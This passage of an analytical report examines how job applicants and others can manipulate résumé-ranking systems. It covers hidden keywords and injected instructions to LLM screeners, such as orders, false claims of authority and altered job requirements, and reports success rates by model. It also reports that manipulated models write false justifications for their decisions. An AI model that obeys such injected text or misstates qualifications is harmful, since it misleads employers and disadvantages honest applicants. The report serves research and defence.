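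### What if the pool changes during the tests?

All these counts assume that only the attacker's changes affect the ranking. Suppose a pool grows from 100 to 250 applications while an applicant makes 51 queries. If the new applicants are as good as the existing ones, someone in 40th place falls to about 100th even if their application stays the same. That is slightly more than one place per query, so a keyword that raises the applicant by one place would seem to have no effect.

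Resubmitting the unedited résumé alongside each test corrects for the drift but raises the number of queries from 51 to 100. Resubmitting it only after every five tests would use fewer queries but be less accurate.

An attacker with a surrogate also has to keep it up to date. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* describes an attack that promotes a web page for a group of about 20 related queries at once. The researchers changed the document collection or the ranker four times, and after each change they trained the surrogate further on new results from the target. The table shows the average rise for pages that began near the bottom of the top 100.

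| Situation | Attack with an updated surrogate | Query words added once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 37 places | 33 places |
| New documents arrive | 34 places | 30 places |
| Documents disappear | 55 places | 46 places |
| The ranker learns to push down pages that rose sharply | 17 places | 7 places |

New documents made little difference, even to an attacker who never updated their text. If the same is true of résumés, a growing pool makes it harder to measure which keywords help, but those keywords still help. Updating the surrogate mattered more when the ranker changed in response to attacks, and each update required more results from the target.

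### What if the ranker gives different answers to the same résumé?

Some rankers, including those built on language models, can return a different rank each time. The applicant then has to repeat each test and take an average. If the rank of an unchanged résumé varies with a standard deviation of *s* places, and a keyword is worth *d* places, the difference between two averages of *n* tests is twice its typical error when

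$$n = \frac{8s^2}{d^2}$$

Suppose the rank typically varies by five places. Detecting a keyword that raises the résumé five places then takes 8 tests with the word and 8 without it. Detecting one that raises it two places takes 50 of each. Testing 50 such keywords, with one shared set of 50 tests for the unedited résumé, takes 51 × 50 = 2,550 queries instead of 51.

But random variation can help an applicant who sees only accept or reject. If a ranker is perfectly consistent, a résumé in 12th place never makes a top-ten cutoff, and an edit that lifts it to 11th still gets a rejection. If the ranks vary, the software will accept the résumé some of the time, and slightly more often after the edit, so the applicant can use the acceptance rate as a rough score. Ilyas and colleagues had to add noise to their pictures to get this information, but an applicant facing an inconsistent ranker can get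 it by submitting the same résumé enough times.

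## What access do real applicants have, and what do they do with it?

Some of the attacks described so far need no outputs from the ranker, and others need thousands. Someone who applies for a job in the usual way gets one response at most. Often it never comes, and when it does, it may take weeks and combines the software's ranking with the recruiter's judgement. Half of applicants say an employer stopped replying to them after an interview, according to Greenhouse, a company that sells recruiting software (cited in Fortune, 2025). Applicants who never got an interview probably hear back even less often.

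An applicant who is testing a résumé learns less from silence than from a rejection, because silence can mean that the software ranked the résumé low, that the employer filled the job early, or that nobody has looked yet.

Recruiters see much more. In Greenhouse's matching feature, the employer chooses a few skills and rates the importance of each. The software then puts every applicant it can process into one of four categories, from "strong match" to "limited match". Jobvite's *Talent Fit* labels only the applicants who match. Hireology's *AI Match*, still in testing, checks each application for attributes the employer has defined, marks each attribute as found, missing or unclear, and moves the applicants with the most matches to the top.

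In systems like these, better wording may gain an applicant nothing. Greenhouse lists the applicants within each category by application date, so a keyword moves a résumé up only if it raises it to a higher category, which can put it ahead of everyone left in the old one. The gains of ten or twenty places that researchers measured came from rankers that order every résumé by an exact score.

Greenhouse also gives employers a sample notice telling applicants that the software compares résumés with the employer's chosen requirements. The notice lets applicants ask for more information or a different method of evaluation, but it doesn't offer to tell them their category. Employers can also let applicants opt out of the software, in which case a person has to assess them.

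### What can applicants see before they apply?

Some career sites give applicants a hint of how well they match a job. Eightfold, whose software many large employers use, scores each pairing of a candidate and a job from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, and employers can rank candidates by that score. According to Eightfold, candidates can upload a résumé to a career site that runs the software and see which jobs may suit them. An applicant could presumably edit the résumé, upload it again and check whether the job they want now appears.

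Seeing jobs ranked for their own résumé is probably the closest that ordinary applicants come to querying an employer's ranker. The results are hard to use because the employer compares candidates for one job, while the applicant sees a comparison of jobs for one résumé. Suppose a résumé scores 3.5 for the job the applicant wants and 4 for two others. If adding "Docker" raises all three scores by 0.5, that job stays in third place and the edit appears to have done nothing, even though it may have moved the applicant past dozens of rivals on the employer's list.

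Eightfold has also run a job exchange where job seekers see more. *What you should do with your job matches on Workforce Exchange* describes flags that mark a job as a "good match" or "strong match", and Eightfold tells job seekers that the hiring company will see the same match. If the matches look wrong, it advises them to add skills and descriptions to their profile, and they can look up the skills associated with jobs they didn't match. It says to add only skills they really have, but this is otherwise the procedure of a black-box attacker, who makes a change, looks at the result and makes another.

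An applicant and an employer may give the same model different information. Eightfold's score can take into account skills that the employer has asked for separately. If the employer has connected its LinkedIn recruiting account, the score can also use career information from LinkedIn. An applicant who tests only a résumé might therefore get a different score from the one the employer sees.

### Job boards and résumé scanners as stand-ins

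Many more applicants can see a match rating from a company that doesn't run the employer's ranker. LinkedIn compares a user's profile with the required and preferred qualifications for a job. Paying users also get a rating of high, medium or low and can see whether they are a "Top Applicant", according to a LinkedIn announcement quoted by Social Media Today. The "Top Applicant" label is unusual because it compares the user with other applicants.

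Other services vary in how much detail they give. New Zealand's public job site sorts a person's matches into strong and partial, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Get set up for job matching*. Geographic Solutions' *How Well Do You Match Up to a Job Listing?* describes software that shows a percentage for skills and a comparison of the person's skills with those the job requires.

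Résumé scanners are the most obvious surrogates because they are designed to help applicants test drafts. iHire's *What is iScore Resume Match?* describes a tool that compares the keywords in a résumé with those in a job posting and returns a score of up to 100%. iHire tells applicants that a high score means they "will sail past an ATS" (applicant tracking system), but it can't know this because each employer chooses its own software and criteria.

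A keyword scanner probably predicts the results of a keyword filter fairly well and a language model's judgement much less well. Applicants can do most of the scanner's work by hand if they read the advertisement and check which of its terms are missing from their résumé. In the web-search experiments by Bigdeli and colleagues, attacks that used a borrowed model did no better than pasting the search query into the page. A scanner could still help applicants who overlook terms, but it may also lead them to work for the last few percentage points of a score that the employer doesn't use.

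### Would extra applications or accounts give an applicant more queries?

The simplest way to get more answers from the employer's own system is to apply more than once. If the employer takes two weeks to reply, 51 tests in a row would take almost two years. Sending all 51 applications at once would be faster, but the applicant would need a different name and contact details for each, and so many similar résumés might attract attention.

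Some people send several applications for the same job. The news organisation The Markup received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising for an engineer. Losowsky (2026), in *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop*, describes reading them all and finding the same phone numbers and email addresses under different names. In at least one case, two completely different résumés had the same name, address and phone number. Losowsky took the advertisement off three job boards in less than a day, and few suspicious applications arrived after that.

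These people were probably trying to get an interview under a false identity. Nothing suggests that they were testing a ranker, and they couldn't have learned anything about one, because The Markup doesn't use AI to screen résumés. But the case shows that an employer who gets a burst of odd applications can notice shared contact details without special software, and can close the channel the applications come through.

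An employer account would give an applicant much better feedback. According to Indeed's *Matched Candidates*, subscribers see matching candidates as soon as they post a job, and every subscription includes unlimited résumé searches. Someone with a résumé on the site could in principle subscribe as an employer, post a similar job and see whether their own résumé appeared. The subscription price would then limit the attack more than the number of queries would. A Greenhouse account would give even more detail, because Greenhouse highlights the words in each résumé that match the employer's criteria. Few attacks in the research literature have such detailed feedback.

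An attacker who posted a fake vacancy would still have to guess the real employer's criteria and would not have the real applicant pool. The posting would also deceive anyone who applied and probably breach the provider's terms. There is no good public evidence that applicants do this. A company that sells résumé advice would have a stronger motive than a single applicant, because it could spread the cost over many customers.

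The table places these interfaces on the scale of access levels.

| Interface | What the applicant sees | Whose ranker it is | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary application | An interview, a rejection or silence, often weeks later | The employer's | No-query before applying; accept/reject with a budget of about one afterwards |
| Several applications under different names | The same, several times | The employer's | Black-box with accept/reject, until someone notices |
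| Career site or job exchange run by Eightfold | Suggested jobs, sometimes with a match flag | The same vendor's, perhaps with different inputs | Black-box with coarse feedback |
| LinkedIn | A summary of matching qualifications; a rating of high, medium or low for paying users | LinkedIn's | No-query on an employer that uses other software, with a surrogate |
| iHire's scanner | A percentage for any résumé and job posting | iHire's | No-query, with a surrogate that gives scores |
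| Employer account with the same vendor | Match categories and matching words, or the top of a list | The same vendor's, with guessed criteria | Gray-box |

Most applicants are therefore no-query attackers when they submit the real application, though some can practise on something similar beforehand. None of these interfaces shows an applicant's exact rank in the real pool after every change, which the attacker could see in the 2021 ranking experiment by Samadi and colleagues.

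### What access do recruiters, vendor staff and intruders have?

Recruiters have access that applicants lack. In Greenhouse, changing the chosen skills or their importance makes the software rescore all the applicants at the first review stage. A recruiter with the right permissions can therefore try different settings and see how everyone's scores change. Recruiters can also override an individual applicant's match by hand, so one who wanted to help a friend wouldn't need to experiment. The software can keep a history of who changed the criteria and when, which might reveal a change made to suit one person.

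Telling a friend the criteria would be harder to trace. Greenhouse recommends that employers choose four to six key skills, few enough to fit in a text message. An applicant who received that list would learn more about the ranker than dozens of tests could reveal, without querying it. With Hireology's system, the equivalent would be leaking the employer's written instructions for judging each attribute.

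Some of the vendor's staff may have white-box access, since they maintain the model and its code. The public gets only a general description. Eightfold's *AI-powered talent matching*, written by one of its engineers, says the system was designed to go beyond keyword search and consider the meaning of a person's experience. An applicant can infer that copying single words may not be enough, but can't calculate a score. There is no well-documented public case of a vendor's employee changing applicants' ranks, but outsiders would find such a change hard to detect.

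In July 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry disclosed that they had logged in to a test restaurant's account on McHire, a hiring site for McDonald's restaurants, using "123456" as both username and password. A second flaw then let them read other applicants' chats and contact details by changing a number in a request. The database held about 64 million records. Paradox.ai, which runs the site, fixed the flaws soon after the researchers reported them.

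Carroll and Curry were looking for security flaws to report. Their intrusion gave them information about the applicant pool, but they didn't show that they could change anyone's rank. The intrusion also supports the argument by Eykholt and colleagues that research on attacking models can overlook easier ways into a system, since guessing a password takes less skill than searching for keywords.

### How does the law change what applicants can find out?

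Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. If a decision with serious consequences was fully automated, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can count as such a decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's match score, but probably not when a recruiter reads every résumé and gives the score little weight.

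A second ruling, in February 2025, covered what the explanation must contain. A phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to know which of their data the system had used and how, and that a mathematical formula alone wouldn't be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to explain how much different data would have changed the result.

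An employer might tell a rejected applicant that two more years of experience would have put them on the shortlist. Such an explanation would give the applicant the answer to a query they never had to submit. But the employer normally has a month to reply, and the job may be gone by then. Courts and regulators can also weigh the applicant's right to an explanation against trade secrets. One explanation is not enough for the kind of search described in the previous section, but if an employer reuses its criteria, applicants could learn more by comparing their explanations.

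The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision. Systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates count as high-risk. The Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the technical protections must cover manipulated training data, attacks on confidential information, and inputs designed to cause model errors.

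A résumé with hidden instructions fits that last category fairly clearly. A truthful résumé that uses the words of the advertisement probably doesn't, because the higher rank may be correct. It is also debatable whether an applicant is an unauthorised third party, since the employer invited them to submit a document. Regulators and courts haven't had to settle this, because the duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for hiring systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

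New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit and publish a summary of it. Eightfold's most recent audit, for example, dates from March 2026. Each summary compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. It can show applicants that one group scores above the median more often than another, but it doesn't give them their own scores.

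The New York law also requires employers to tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, at least ten business days before using it. This notice could help applicants more than the audit does, because they receive it in time to change their résumés. A specific notice reveals part of what a recruiter could leak, but applicants learn nothing new from one that mentions only "skills and experience".

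Other American states are still changing their rules. Colorado, for example, has replaced its original AI law with one that has narrower notice and disclosure duties and takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

### Could a lawsuit force a vendor to reveal its scores?

Two job seekers, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in California in January 2026. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they allege that Eightfold collects data from sources such as social media, scores applicants from 0 to 5, and gives them no meaningful chance to review or dispute the result. The Act, passed in 1970, regulates companies that gather information about people and sell reports on them, including to employers. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that it already gives applicants the right to see and correct reports like Eightfold's.

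Kistler complained to the *New York Times*, in a remark National Law Review quotes, that the company gave no feedback, "so I can't address the issues". Feedback such as a score would help honest applicants correct errors, but it would also let an attacker check whether an invented skill had worked.

Eightfold denies the allegations and says that it uses data that candidates intentionally share or that its customers provide. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues in its motion to dismiss that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the case had moved to federal court and was still at the pleading stage in late April, so no court had yet decided whether the law applies.

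The dispute over data also matters to attackers because an applicant controls a smaller share of a ranker's input if the ranker uses information from outside the résumé. Tests on a résumé scanner would leave that information out.

Even a win for the plaintiffs might not let applicants see their scores whenever they liked. The law exempts "risk scores or predictors" from the file that a reporting agency must show people on request. But an employer that plans to reject someone because of a report must first give them a copy, which could include the score. That would be more feedback than applicants get now, but they would see only one of eleven possible values per application, and a small edit to the next résumé would often leave the score unchanged.

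Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports on a better-known American case, about discrimination. Workday, a large vendor of human-resources software, must face claims that its tools unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies. Evidence in such a case could reveal details of a ranker, although that isn't the purpose of the case.

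### How many applicants hide text in their résumés?

The best evidence of what applicants actually do comes from Zhang and colleagues, who searched 196,682 of hireEZ's résumés for text that software can read but people can't see. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%.

The résumés came from two datasets. One contains 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's matching product, about 5,000 a month from July 2024 to November 2025. The other contains 113,405 that employers' applicant tracking systems collected between July 2019 and December 2025. The detector flagged 1.19% of the first dataset and 0.91% of the second.

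The longer dataset shows how the rate changed:

| Period | Share of résumés flagged |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2019 to second half of 2023 | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| 2024 | About 1.2% |
| Second half of 2025 | 0.67% |

The rate of hidden injections jumped in 2024 but was back in its old range by late 2025, although Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that injections have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In hireEZ's own product, the rate also fell, from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The number of résumés with hidden text kept growing there because the total number of résumés grew faster than the rate fell. An employer that receives more applications may therefore see more hidden text even though a smaller share of applicants use it.

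The rise and fall are probably not just chance. If the 113,405 résumés were spread evenly over the 13 half-years, a rate of 1.2% would mean about 105 flagged résumés in each half of 2024, compared with 58 at the end of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection encouraged applicants in 2024 and that fear of getting caught discouraged them later, but they didn't test either explanation. A change in which employers or applicants entered the dataset could have had a similar effect.

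Applicants were hiding text in their résumés well before employers commonly used language models to screen them. The hidden text from 2019 consisted mainly of skills, experience and other job-related content, which would have helped the résumés match keyword searches.

### What do they hide?

Data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged cases in hireEZ's own product and 95.7% in the longer dataset. The hidden text was most often a list of skills, but other applicants hid work experience, qualifications or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement.

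Only about 140 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contained instructions to a language model, or roughly one in 1,400 of all the résumés studied. About 60% of these combined several techniques, and 28% only told the software to favour the applicant. Instructions were more common in the newer dataset, and Zhang and colleagues think their use might grow. But the datasets also come from different sources, so the difference isn't clear evidence of a trend.

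Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the preference for data over instructions. Many systems first sort a résumé's contents into fields such as skills and education, and an instruction may be lost in that step. A hidden skill can also help with a keyword filter, an embedding model or a language model, while an instruction can work only on a system that might follow it.

Hiding text doesn't seem to require technical expertise. Applicants in engineering and information technology accounted for the most cases because there were so many of them, but their rates were only average or slightly above. Marketing and project management had higher rates in both datasets. People with master's degrees hid text slightly more often than those with bachelor's degrees, at 1.26% and 1.07% in the newer dataset. The rate for people with doctorates was about half that, based on only seven cases. These differences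 are too small to be useful in judging an individual applicant.

### Are these applicants testing their attacks?

All the hidden text in the flagged résumés was readable, and the instructions followed patterns that people already share online. None of the résumés contained the strings of unrelated words that gradient attacks and similar methods tend to produce. The applicants the study detected therefore behaved like attackers who make no queries.

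This fits the limited access described above, but some applicants may still have tested their text. If an applicant tried 50 keywords on a scanner and hid the best ten, the result would look the same as a list of skills written by guesswork. The study therefore gives strong evidence that applicants didn't optimise text token by token, but only weak evidence that they didn't test keywords, which is simpler and more likely.

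Several slightly reworded versions of one person's résumé, all sent to the same job, would be a better sign of testing. hireEZ removed names and contact details before the analysis to protect applicants' privacy, which makes such versions hard to recognise. The study doesn't report looking for them.

### How far can the 1% be trusted?

Zhang and colleagues estimate from manual checks that 86% of the detector's flags were correct. If that holds for both datasets, about 1,750 résumés (0.9%) contained hidden injections.

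They nevertheless call their figure a lower bound, because the detector also misses some cases. They checked 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but this sample is too small to settle how many cases the detectors miss. If the detectors had missed injections in 1% of the résumés they passed, the true rate would be roughly double the reported figure, yet a sample of 100 would still contain no injections more than a third of the time. The real share could be somewhat below 1% or well above it.

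All the résumés also came through hireEZ, and employers that use it may attract different applicants from those that don't. The two datasets aren't fully independent evidence, because they share this source and were searched with the same detector.

The study counts only hidden text, so it leaves out visible text tailored to the job, which is probably more common. Losowsky cites a report that 65% of job seekers use AI tools to find work, including tools that tailor a résumé to each job. Some of the résumés that The Markup received described work that matched its advertisement almost perfectly but made no sense for the stated employer. One applicant claimed to have worked with journalists on data dashboards at a trucking company, and another claimed to have built The Markup's own website. A search for hidden text would miss these claims because they were in plain view. It would also miss the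 truthful keywords that Samadi and colleagues count as a rank attack.

The 1% doesn't measure successful attacks either. The résumés came without any record of who got an interview, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test the injections on live hiring systems, to avoid harming applicants or disrupting employers. Controlled experiments can test whether hidden text changes a language model's ranking.

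## What changes when a language model ranks the résumés?

To beat a keyword or embedding ranker, an applicant has to find out which words raise the score, which requires knowledge of the software or many test results. With an LLM ranker, the applicant may need neither, because they can write a sentence in plain English telling the model how to judge them. They don't need to know anything about vectors, weights or the other résumés to do this.

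The weakness arises because the software usually joins the employer's instructions, the job description and one or more résumés into a single text, which the model reads as one sequence of tokens. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and nothing in the sequence forces a model to follow only the employer's instructions and treat the résumés as material to assess.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) divides the prompt into a region for the employer's instructions and a region for the applicant's data. On this account, an injection works when some of the applicant's text ends up in the instruction region. If a system pastes the résumé directly after the instructions with no marked boundary, every applicant has text in the instruction region.

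Marking the boundary between a document and the instructions isn't always enough, because the model may still disregard it. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways language models can fail when ranking web passages. A model may not recognise where a document ends and the instructions begin, or it may follow the wrong instructions when they conflict.

### What kinds of text do attackers inject?

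Researchers have tested several types, which differ in how openly they try to direct the model:

- Praise calls the applicant excellent without giving any evidence. Baxi and colleagues call this "descriptive" injection.
- An order tells the model which verdict to return, which they call "instructive" injection.
- A false claim of authority tells the model that a manager has already chosen the applicant or waived a requirement. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested this type.
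- A lowered standard asks the model to accept related experience as proof of a required skill. Roy and colleagues tested this too.
- Altered job requirements tell the model that the employer has relaxed the vacancy. Mu and colleagues compared this with hidden keywords, invented work experience and a direct order.
- A replacement task tells the model to stop judging relevance and simply pick the document that contains a certain marker. Qian and colleagues paired this with a replacement criterion, which keeps the ranking task but redefines what counts as relevant.

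Most of these attacks need no more knowledge than the job advertisement provides. The replacement task is an exception because its text has to fit the model's answer format, such as a choice between A and B. Qian and colleagues therefore classify it as a gray-box attack and the replacement criterion as fully black-box.

### How far does one sentence move a résumé?

Baxi and colleagues used an advertisement for an IT support specialist that asked for at least five years' experience. They wrote ten synthetic résumés from one template, all with exactly five years, and had each model rank them with and without one added sentence, which was either praise or a command. They shuffled the résumés in every run and randomly put the sentence near the top or bottom of the résumé.

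The average starting place among ten is 5.5, so even a sentence that always moved its résumé to first place would raise it by only 4.5 places on average. A résumé that starts in first place can't rise, so the success rate can't exceed 90%.

| Model | Added sentence | Average gain (at most 4.5) | Success rate (at most 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.16 places | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Order | 4.09 places | 85.4% |
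| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.64 places | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Order | 2.36 places | 59.7% |

On DeepSeek, either sentence was therefore close to a guarantee of first place. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but often obeyed the order.

The figures for praise on GPT-4o-mini are odd. If praise raised a résumé's rank in only 7.4% of runs, those rises must have averaged at least 8.6 places to produce an overall average gain of 0.64 places. The largest possible rise is nine places. Either praise worked almost only for résumés that started at the bottom, or one of the figures is wrong.

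Equal résumés are also the easiest case for an attacker, because the model has little basis for ranking one above another and a small cue can decide the order. The experiment did not test a neutral added sentence as a control, so some of the gain may come from the résumé simply being different from the other nine, which are near-copies.

### Can a weaker applicant overtake stronger ones?

In the second experiment, some applicants were better qualified than others. Five of the ten résumés listed ten years' experience and the other five listed five years. One résumé at a time included the added sentence.

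| Model | Added sentence | Gain for a stronger applicant | Gain for a weaker applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 1.5 places | 3.0 places |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Order | 2.0 places | 6.5 places |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.1 places | 0.0 places |
| GPT-4o-mini | Order | 1.0 places | 2.6 places |

The stronger applicants gained less on DeepSeek mainly because they had less room to rise. If they held the top five places, they started third on average and could gain an average of only two places, which is almost exactly what they gained from the order.

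Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection can "occasionally" lift a weaker applicant above a stronger one, which understates the effect of the injected order on DeepSeek. The five weaker applicants out of ten can't have started lower than eighth on average, so an average gain of 6.5 places means they finished no lower than 1.5 on average. They must have come first in about half the runs or more, ahead of five people with twice their experience. "Occasionally" better describes the results on GPT-4o-mini, where the same order lifted them from around eighth to between fifth and sixth.

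All ten applicants met the advertised minimum and differed little except in years of experience. An applicant who lacked a required skill might gain less, because the missing skill would be a clearer reason for rejection.

### What happens when many applicants do it?

To measure how injection loses its effect as more applicants use it, Baxi and colleagues added the sentences to every possible group of the ten equal résumés. For groups of five, this meant 252 combinations in each of 30 runs. DeepSeek was the model mentioned earlier whose success rate approached zero at about eight attackers.

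Part of this decline is simple arithmetic. Suppose the text worked perfectly, so that *k* résumés with it always took the top *k* places. Their average place would be (*k* + 1)/2, and their average gain would be

$$5.5 - \frac{k+1}{2} = 5 - \frac{k}{2}$$

A single attacker would gain 4.5 places, five attackers would gain 2.5 places each, and eight would gain only one place each. With *k* attackers, the applicants without the text would drop *k*/2 places on average, so with eight attackers the two honest applicants would each drop four places.

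Arithmetic explains only part of the decline. With eight perfect attackers, more than half of the altered résumés would still rise at least one place, but the measured success rate was near zero. The text seems to have had less effect on DeepSeek's ranking when nearly every résumé contained it.

Zhang and colleagues found instructions to a language model in only about one real résumé in 1,400, so an applicant who hides them in a pool of 250 will usually be the only one. The hidden text worked best when only one applicant used it, but that result comes from pools of ten, and nobody knows whether it holds for 250.

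Baxi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the mixed pools when only the stronger or only the weaker applicants used the text. The order gave the weaker group larger gains at first, but these also shrank as more of the group used the text.

### What if the model labels résumés instead of ranking them?

The screener that Mu and colleagues tested gives each résumé one of three labels, from no match to strong match, so an attacker doesn't have to outrank other applicants. Using 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements, they injected four types of text in four positions and counted how often the label rose.

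The table gives some of their results, averaged over the positions, with no defence in place.

| Model | Order | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | Altered job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3 8B without reasoning | 32.5% | 22.5% | 46.2% | 81.2% |
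| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 23.3% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |

Text that altered the job requirements usually worked best. It was also much longer than the one-line order and told the model several times to accept everyone, so repetition may have contributed as much to its success as the altered requirements did.

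Hidden keywords did worst on nearly every model, although real applicants most often use a hidden list of skills. Invented experience beat direct instructions in 10 of the 12 model settings tested, so it may be more useful to an attacker, at least against screeners of this kind. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of invented experience, because it came with a line declaring the applicant a perfect match.

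Success rates also depend on how many résumés a model has already given the top label, since those can't rise. In a separate comparison on 463 pairs, Qwen3 without reasoning called 19% of the applicants strong matches, which leaves 81% that could rise. The altered requirements raised 81.2%, so they seem to have worked on almost every résumé that could rise.

Reasoning before answering made models harder to manipulate. Attack success rates against GPT-5 mini fell from over 90% at its minimal reasoning setting to between 9% and 38% at its high one. Mu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's approach to safety training made the GPT-5 models vulnerable, but the gap between the two settings suggests that the amount of reasoning matters at least as much. Strangely, keywords worked as well as orders at the minimal setting, perhaps because the model was responding to any extra text, whatever it contained.

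The best position for the text varied by model. The end of the résumé worked best on GPT-4o-mini, while fields such as the applicant's name or current job worked better on Claude and Gemini. An applicant who didn't know which model was ranking the résumés couldn't choose the best position in advance.

The most worrying result is that attacks can make models rate clearly unsuitable applicants higher. Three human reviewers labelled 61 pairs and all agreed that 19 weren't a match. The models rejected 94.7% of these without an attack, but an attack raised the label 42.2% of the time, averaged over all models, texts and positions. The sample is small, but the effect is large, and these weren't close cases that any small cue could decide.

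### Does it matter how the model compares applicants?

Employers can ask a language model to rank documents in at least four ways:

- Pointwise: the model judges one document at a time, as in the tests by Mu and colleagues.
- Pairwise: the model picks the better of two documents. Comparing everyone in a pool of 250 with everyone else takes 31,125 comparisons.
- Listwise: the model puts several documents in order at once, as in the tests by Baxi and colleagues.
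- Setwise: the model picks the best document from a small set, and the software repeats this with new sets until it has a ranking.

Qian and colleagues attacked the last three with web passages that human judges had rated for relevance to search queries. They recorded which passage the model chose, then added text to one it hadn't chosen and asked again. Sets and lists contained four passages, and the attack succeeded if the model then put the altered passage first.

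*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to more models. The table gives the success rates it reports when the replacement criterion is placed at the end of the passage.

| Model | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 96% | 97% |
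| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 3% | 5% | No valid rankings |

Setwise ranking was the weakest method on small models, but the choice of method made almost no difference on larger ones. The replacement task succeeded in more than 90% of pairwise comparisons on every model in the table except Flan-T5-XL, where it succeeded in only 4%. It worked even on the two small Qwen3 models that had resisted the replacement criterion. The replacement task seemed to work less well on lists, but Yin and colleagues found an error in the original text for that case and left the case out of their later comparisons.

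These rates are high enough to put a résumé first even in a large pool, since a résumé whose text wins every comparison ranks first however many applicants there are. Extra keywords don't have this effect on an embedding ranker, because each one raises the score by only a limited amount.

More capable models were generally easier to manipulate, probably because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. In one exception, the replacement criterion worked on Qwen3's smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, in 75% of pairwise comparisons, far more often than on the next two larger versions.

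Flan-T5 resisted the attacks best by a wide margin. It is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions and another then writes the answer. The other models in the table read from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions makes a model less likely to follow whatever instruction comes last, but they didn't test this explanation.

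Flan-T5's resistance came with only a small loss of accuracy. When the models reordered 100 search results with no attack, Flan-T5-XL scored 69 out of 100 on nDCG@10, the measure of ranking quality used earlier for job matching, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 73. When every irrelevant result contained the attack text, Flan-T5-XL's score didn't fall, but Llama's dropped to between 7 and 30. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could realistically alter every irrelevant document, so Llama's drop is a worst case.

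An employer can't assume that Flan-T5 would rank résumés as well as it ranked the web passages, which averaged 56 words, because a résumé is much longer. Length may also weaken the attack on other models, because success rates tended to be lower on collections of longer documents, where the injected text makes up a smaller share of the model's input.

### Do newer models still follow instructions in a résumé?

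Roy and colleagues published the most recent of these résumé experiments in November 2026. They tested four models with public weights: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and the older GPT-OSS-120B. The models screened synthetic résumés for 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, and were supposed to shortlist only applicants who met every mandatory requirement. The researchers injected an order, a false claim of authority or a lowered standard at the top, middle or end of the résumé.

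With no protection, three of the four models frequently followed the instructions in the text. Roy and colleagues report a figure of about 96% for unprotected résumés, presumably for the most compliant models. Simple changes to the prompt made some models comply much less often, but Nemotron still complied even when the software marked the whole résumé as untrusted. Newer models are therefore not immune, although the experiment didn't include the closed models an employer might rent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

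A successful attack can also add errors to the model's explanation of its decision. Roy and colleagues compared 2,191 pairs of assessments, each with one made under an attempted manipulation and one made without it. Some of the manipulations were improper requests by the employer's own staff. In all 93 pairs where the decision switched to the one the attacker wanted, the manipulated justification contained a new error, such as recording a missing qualification as met. This happened in 8 of the 2,098 pairs where the decision stayed the same. A recruiter who reads the model's reasons instead of the résumé could therefore find a false but convincing case for the applicant.

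Ordinary claims of skill also work on these models. In a separate test without injected instructions, adding evidence of three preferred skills raised the average score for all 14 jobs on three of the models, and for nine of the 14 on Nemotron. On any one model, the same additions changed how often the applicant was shortlisted for at most four of the 14 jobs. For one software job, the skills raised the average score MiniMax gave from 72 to 81 out of 100, but MiniMax already shortlisted the applicant every time without them, so only an attacker who could see scores would learn that the skills helped.

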